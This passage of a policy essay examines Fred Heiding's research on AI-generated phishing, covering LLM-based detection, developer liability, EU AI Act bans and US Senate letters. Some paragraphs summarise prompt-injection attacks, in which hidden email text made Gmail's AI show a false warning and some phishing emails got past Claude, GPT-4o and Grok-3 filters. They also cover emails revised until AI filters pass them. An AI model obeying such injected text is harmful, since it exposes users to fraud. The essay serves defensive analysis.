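However, $136 is a deliberately cautious estimate of the loss. Heiding and colleagues note that a targeted fraud against a company can bring in $10,000 or more, and victims may also have to pay for the clean-up. Preventing one such fraud could justify many false alarms in a finance department that pays invoices by email, but not in a mailbox that handles mostly newsletters.

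### "Fundamental limitations" and "ready and effective"

In November 2025, Heiding and Lermen wrote that AI detection faces "fundamental limitations" when attackers adapt to it. In February 2026, they and their co-authors told organisations not to wait before deploying AI defences, because "the technology is ready and effective". The journal received the second paper in October 2025 and the revised version that December, so Heiding was working on both at about the same time, and the two statements do not necessarily show a change of mind.

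One limitation is that a message's content does not reveal the intention behind it, which is also his point about refusals. A filter has an advantage over a model asked to write an email, because it also has information about the sender. This may be how Claude caught every expert-written email in the experiment. Alternatively, Claude may flag any unexpected invitation from a stranger, including honest ones. To find out, the researchers would have to test it on real invitations from professors, and their 18 legitimate emails may have included few or none.

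Heiding and Lermen also warn that attackers can use the same models as defenders and revise an email until it passes. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found that six recent models working as email assistants caught every phishing email from public archives. But four of nine models caught fewer than 10% of emails adapted to fool such assistants. A high score on old phishing emails is therefore weak evidence that a model would catch those of an attacker who prepares. Real attackers face some obstacles that a benchmark removes, since they may not know which model a company uses, what instructions it has or what other checks surround it.

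Their remaining worry is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text hidden in a message as an instruction. They cite hidden text in an email that led Gmail's AI to show a false security warning, and a public contest in which attackers eventually beat every defence of an AI email assistant. Hasan and colleagues measured lower success rates against phishing filters. One type of injection got 1.3% of phishing emails past Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2% past GPT-4o and 12.3% past Grok-3. Across a mix of six types, the rates were between 1.1% and 2.9%.

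Filters may be able to remove some of this text before the model reads it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), which draws on 3.8 million reported emails, describes invisible text as a routine way to evade detection. The researchers discarded it to study only what a recipient sees. A filter could do the same, but that would not stop instructions in the visible text.

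The two statements are compatible if "effective" means that an LLM catches phishing that other filters miss, as long as the attacker has not prepared for it, but not if it means that organisations can depend on the LLM. Heiding and colleagues leave tests of deliberate evasion and of live email systems to future work, so their evidence does not yet justify the word "ready". In the November paper, Heiding and Lermen call sender authentication a more robust defence.

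### Profiles of people's weaknesses

Heiding also wants defenders to copy the attackers' method. His phishing tool compiles a profile of a person, and the 2026 paper proposes using that profile to teach the person which attacks are most likely to fool them and to adjust their spam filter to their habits and biases. Public information about them could also be sorted by whether it is useful to them, to attackers, to both or to neither. They could then start by deleting whatever helps only attackers.

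The deletion idea is modest and needs no permanent record. Personalised training is more speculative, and the team has not tested it. In the San Diego trial, advice tailored to the email an employee had just fallen for worked about as well as generic advice. That result is discouraging but not decisive, because the advice was not tailored to the employee.

The obvious objection is privacy. Spear phishers could use files on how to deceive each employee, so a company that keeps them for its whole staff gives thieves a reason to steal them. An employer could also use them to judge people, and the tool occasionally profiles the wrong person. Filters that learn a person's routines also need access to private correspondence. The researchers who studied the 3.8 million emails removed recipients' addresses before sending any text to a commercial LLM, but a personalised filter has to identify the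 recipient. Keeping the profile on the person's own device, under their control, would reduce these risks.

### Why attackers may move first

Heiding expects AI to help both attackers and defenders but thinks attackers may benefit sooner. In the 2024 article, he and his co-authors argued that AI helps the two about equally in areas such as detecting malicious network traffic, but favours attackers when the target is a person. The 2026 paper adds that an attacker can start as soon as the tool works and keep whatever it earns, while an organisation has to fit a filter into its systems, change its policies and persuade staff to trust it. Attackers can also try many versions of an email quickly and learn from the results.

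Mistakes also cost attackers less than defenders. A failed phishing email costs the attacker about five cents, so a tool that fails half the time is still worth using. A filter that wrongly blocks a job offer or an invoice can cost its owner far more, so a careful company has good reason to test a filter for longer than a criminal would test a phishing tool.

But defenders don't all have to act separately. Litvak notes that Gmail and Outlook already offer LLM features that flag suspicious messages. When a large provider adds such a filter, its customers are protected without building their own, and the provider can test it on far more legitimate email than Heiding's team had.

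## What he asks of AI developers and governments

A filter protects only the people whose email passes through it. Heiding also wants laws that would make phishing harder to carry out, most of them aimed at the companies that build the models. He and O'Neill addressed their proposals to the US government in the May 2025 Lawfare essay. Heiding added more with Lermen in their November 2025 paper on older victims, and with colleagues in an appendix to the February 2026 journal paper.

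| Proposal | May 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | Congress should define it clearly | For losses due to inadequate safeguards | When models enable practices the EU bans |
| Testing models | Continual risk assessment and regular independent audits | Common industry tests | Compulsory before release |
| Monitoring for misuse | – | Compulsory | Yes |
| Checking users' identity | – | – | Yes |
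| Verifying email senders | – | Signatures and optional digital identity | – |
| Checking who buys internet domains | – | Required by law | – |
| Protecting vulnerable groups | – | Yes, with no details | – |
| International cooperation | A global baseline through the UN | – | Yes |

### Where each proposal would interrupt a fraud

A phishing campaign needs a model, an email, a way to send it, a recipient who believes it and finally a payment. Pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities before its release, would act earliest. Heiding and colleagues want developers to use methods like their own, so a developer might have a new model write phishing emails and send them to volunteers. Groups of 25 would be too small to detect a rise in the click-through rate from 44% to 54%, which would take about 390 people per group at the usual statistical standards.

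A large company could afford to test whether its model can write convincing phishing emails, but the result would not help it decide what to do. Models from 2024 could already write such emails, and nobody proposes withdrawing them all. It would be more useful to test whether a model's safeguards hold and how many legitimate requests they block. Such tests matter most for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

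Compulsory monitoring would interrupt a campaign while the criminal is using the model. Some developers already monitor use voluntarily, and a law would extend this to those that do less. User authentication would tie each account to a verified person or company, making it harder for banned users to return. It would also burden a great many honest users, and criminals could get around it. Scammers can make convincing fake identity documents with free image generators, according to Ben Winters's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), his Senate testimony for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America.

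Identity checks on domain buyers would make phishing emails harder to send. In the journal paper's cost model, a domain costs about $1 and lasts for about 100 emails before spam filters flag it. An attacker would need about 99 domains to reach the 9,878 people needed to recover the cost of the phishing tool. If every purchase required proof of identity, the attacker would need either dozens of false identities or a registrar that didn't notice one customer buying dozens of domains. This may be the least intrusive of Heiding's proposals, since most people never buy a domain. Attackers could still use hacked accounts, free email addresses or registrars in countries without the rule.

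Sender authentication would help the recipient. The sender's system attaches a cryptographic signature, which the recipient's system checks. A criminal who copies a bank's wording still cannot produce the bank's signature. However, a valid signature proves only where a message came from. In the 101-person study, the expert-written email claimed to come from an esteemed researcher at a top university, and the team sent its emails from domains it had bought for the experiment. A signature would have correctly confirmed the domain, but that would not have helped a reader who looked only at the sender's name.

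Digital identity could fill that gap by confirming who the sender is. Heiding and Lermen suggest it as an optional feature of email and messaging services, but recipients could infer little from its absence as long as many honest senders didn't use it.

The idea also came up in April 2026 at a Harvard panel that included Heiding, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, said people will need to know "with certainty who we are dealing with". James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, pointed out that some people have good reasons to hide their names. A victim of domestic abuse may want to prove that she is human, and keep the same pseudonym over time, without revealing who she is. A digital identity system could allow that, but proof that a sender is human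 would not stop a human fraudster. To deter fraud, someone would need to be able to trace the pseudonym to a person, which is the risk the victim wants to avoid.

None of Heiding's proposals deals with the victim's payment. Winters would let banks briefly hold suspicious transfers, which could stop a fraud regardless of which model, if any, wrote the email. He also wants limits on data brokers, who sell the personal details that scammers use to choose victims. Those limits would do less against a tool like Heiding's, which relies on public web pages.

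### Whether the EU has already banned AI phishing

Heiding argues that some of what he wants to prevent is already illegal in Europe. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and, as adopted, bans eight practices. In an online discussion of the 101-person study, he wrote that every model his team had tested conflicted with at least three of them. The journal paper names these as manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition at work or in education.

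The case for manipulation is the strongest, because the clause that bans subliminal techniques also bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and phishing is deceptive by definition. Heiding and colleagues instead call AI phishing subliminal because many volunteers said an email "felt legitimate" but gave no specific reason. That is weak evidence, since people often can't say why a genuine email seems genuine either. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The loss of someone's savings would qualify, but the $136 that the paper counts as the average payoff of a successful fraud might not.

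The clause on vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Heiding's tool looked for circumstances such as a job search, a project deadline or an interest in collaboration, which apply to a large share of working people. The researchers admit that students and academics are not an explicitly protected group, but argue that an attacker could easily use the same tool against older people or people in debt. Scams that target older people because of their age, like those in the November 2025 study, fit the clause much better.

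The claim about emotion recognition fails because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. Heiding's tool read text on web pages. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices give emotion analysis of written text as an example of what the ban does not cover. Heiding's team concedes in the paper that it did not build emotion recognition and says only that the tool's profiling "arguably" amounts to it.

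Article 5 forbids selling, putting into service or using a banned system, so it can apply to both developers and criminals. A criminal who builds a phishing tool on a general model and uses it breaks the ban but is already committing fraud, so the ban adds little. The Act does not ban a model merely for being able to write a deceptive email, but the Commission's guidelines do expect providers of general-purpose systems to take feasible and proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse. That gives Heiding some support, but it amounts to a duty of reasonable care, so a developer does not break the law whenever its model writes a phishing email.

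The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risks". Under the accompanying code of practice, those risks include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU therefore already requires testing for large-scale dangers, but not specifically for phishing.

Heiding and colleagues write that the Act's jurisdiction ends at Europe's borders. In law it reaches further, covering foreign companies and users if people in the EU use their systems' output. But European regulators can do little about an anonymous scammer on another continent, which is why Heiding and colleagues call for international cooperation. O'Neill and Heiding suggest building on existing groups such as the Counter Ransomware Initiative.

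### Whether developers should pay for misuse

Developer liability legally requires a company to pay for harm caused by misuse of its model. European phishing victims are unlikely to receive such payment. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial loss, the usual harm from phishing.

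The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, on the theory that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. Winters cites that decision as an example of deregulation and urges Congress not to create new immunity for AI developers.

Readers of an online summary of the 101-person study argued over whether a chatbot is more like a tool or a service. One knew of no case in which the maker of a general-purpose tool had been held responsible for its misuse, and thought this even less likely for software, because criminals who use it for fraud break their contract with the company. Another replied that a chatbot is a service. This reader argued that few people would think it should be legal for a company's secretaries to research a stranger and write a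 phishing email for a client, and asked why it should be legal for a company to do the same work with AI. The first reader answered that the law treats software services very differently from individual work for hire. Heiding called the question context-dependent and somewhat ambiguous.

Neither comparison settles whether the company should be liable, because much depends on what it knows. A secretary who types an invitation to join a research project has done nothing wrong if the client hides that it is bait, but has done wrong if the client says the goal is to cheat pensioners. Chatbots have written emails in response to both kinds of request, and the argument for liability is much stronger when the user stated the purpose.

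Suppliers sometimes pay for fraud their customers commit. Winters says Epsilon, a marketing company, agreed to pay victims $127.5 million after selling scammers lists of vulnerable older Americans. But a chatbot developer has millions of users it doesn't know, unlike a mailing-list seller, which deals with its clients directly.

Heiding has not been consistent about how far liability should go. In November 2025, he and Lermen suggested liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards, so a company with adequate safeguards would owe nothing. The February 2026 paper would hold developers liable when their models "enable prohibited practices", which could include companies with adequate safeguards.

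An AI-written phishing email costs its recipients $1.72 on average, according to the journal paper's figures, and the attacker pays about four cents for the model's work. If developers had to cover every loss, their liability would exceed their income from personalised emails to strangers once about 2.3% of those emails were phishing. They might then refuse to write such emails at all, including honest ones for recruiters and salespeople. Heiding has warned against restricting legitimate uses in this way, so the November version fits better with the rest of his argument.

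That version needs a definition of "inadequate". At the Harvard panel, Knake proposed a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they had taken certain basic precautions, such as using the current secure version of open-source software. He said that making companies responsible for every harmful error would "kill off software development". He was talking about software flaws in general, but a similar list for phishing could include refusing openly fraudulent requests, monitoring accounts and keeping out banned users.

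Mickens thought such a scheme would be harder to set up than it sounds. He said that people outside the company send commands to an AI system and try to trick it into doing harm, so lawmakers would have to define clearly what companies are liable for and what counts as compliance. A fixed list of requirements could also go out of date as attackers changed their methods, while companies that followed it would still be protected.

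Victims would have trouble proving their case under any of these rules. People can rarely tell from an email's text which model wrote it. Even if a victim proved which model was used, the developer could argue that the criminal would have used another chatbot instead. Hardly anyone would sue an AI company over $136, though a regulator might, or victims might bring a class action. Older Americans would have more reason to sue, since those who reported scams in 2025 had lost an average of $39,000, according to *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). A victim would need the developer's account records to connect a fraud to a model, so liability may depend on Heiding's other proposals.

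### What the US Senate has taken up

Senators have used Heiding's research mainly as evidence that AI makes fraud worse, and have shown less interest in his remedies. In a November 2025 letter to the Senate Aging Committee, Senator Mark Kelly requested a hearing on AI and older Americans and cited the Reuters investigation to which Heiding had contributed (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2025). Kelly's list of reforms to consider included adversarial testing of AI systems and "access to redress when things go wrong", which resemble Heiding's calls for evaluation and liability.

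The closest match to Heiding's agenda came the next month, when Senators Maggie Hassan and Josh Hawley wrote to AI companies, including Anthropic and Google (Joint Economic Committee, 2025). They cited his Harvard Business Review article for the claim that criminals use AI to gather details on their targets. In the letter to Anthropic, they asked whether the company monitors for fraud, how it checks users' identities and how it stops banned users from opening new accounts. They also asked how it distinguishes fraudulent messages from legitimate ones, such as a business's mass promotion, while respecting users' privacy. Heiding's argument about safeguards centres on this difficulty. The senators requested answers by 14 January 2026.

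In a February 2026 letter, Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, who lead the Senate Aging Committee, asked the FTC to extend its review of AI companions to older and disabled people and to examine whether these products have the safeguards needed to discourage fraud (Senate Aging Committee, 2026). They credited the phishing investigation to "Reuters and Harvard University".

Gillibrand and Kelly then wrote to nine companies in July 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and X (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They asked whether the companies test their AI companions before and after release, whether outsiders do the testing, and whether a chatbot can recognise a user who is being scammed, for instance one asking about gift cards or wire transfers. Recognising such users could be a practical form of the protection for vulnerable groups that Heiding calls for but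 does not specify. The senators asked for replies by 31 August.

On the day of the letters, the Senate Aging Committee held the hearing Kelly had asked for and released a staff report, *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026). The report applies the 54% click-through rate from Heiding's journal paper to spear phishing in general, without mentioning how small the experiment was. None of its recommendations would require monitoring, user authentication or pre-deployment evaluation. The closest it comes to developer liability is supporting the NO FAKES Act, which would make people liable for creating AI replicas of someone's voice or image without consent, and platforms liable for knowingly hosting them. The bill could help victims of cloned voices, but phishing emails usually don't contain a voice or a face. The committee has not formally adopted the report's recommendations.

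Senator Mark Kelly's own bills also do little about phishing. According to his office's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*, the Aging with AI Act would fund research on how AI affects older people. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would make companies disclose that a chatbot is AI, protect sensitive conversations and end deceptive design. These rules protect chatbot users, but the user in AI-enabled phishing is the criminal, and the victim may never have used a chatbot.

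The People-First Chatbot Act, a House bill that Winters supports, is closer to Heiding's position because it would require regular safety assessments of chatbots. The Trump administration has focused more on pursuing the criminals. In its National AI Framework, the administration asks Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled scams on older Americans, according to Legis1.

### Everyday fraud and rare catastrophes

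Much of the debate on AI misuse concerns rare disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Phishing would seldom qualify, even when total losses are large, because it consists of many small thefts.

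O'Neill and Heiding argue that these thefts deserve attention first. They call social engineering, which means deceiving people into compromising their own security, the greatest near-term threat from AI in cybersecurity, because deception can succeed despite mistakes. A guessed password has to be exactly right, but a phishing email only has to be plausible, since readers overlook small flaws and fill in missing information. In May 2025, they expected AI to improve more slowly at breaking into computer systems than at deceiving people. That forecast may have been wrong. The Harvard Gazette cites IBM data from 2026 showing that attacks on public-facing software and systems rose 44% in a year and that many of them used AI.

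The essay also connects everyday fraud to national security. North Korean hackers stole more than $1.3 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and another $1.5 billion in one theft in February 2025. O'Neill and Heiding warn that AI would help them steal more, and that the money supports the country's weapons programmes.

Because Heiding studies phishing, he can measure what he warns about by repeating his experiments on each new model, which nobody can do with a pandemic. The choice of subject also affects which remedies make sense. An AI company could compensate victims of ordinary fraud, and frequent claims would soon show which safeguards were failing, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Pre-deployment evaluation is easier to justify for catastrophic risks, because a government has a much better reason to delay a model that could help someone make a weapon than to delay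 one that writes persuasive emails.
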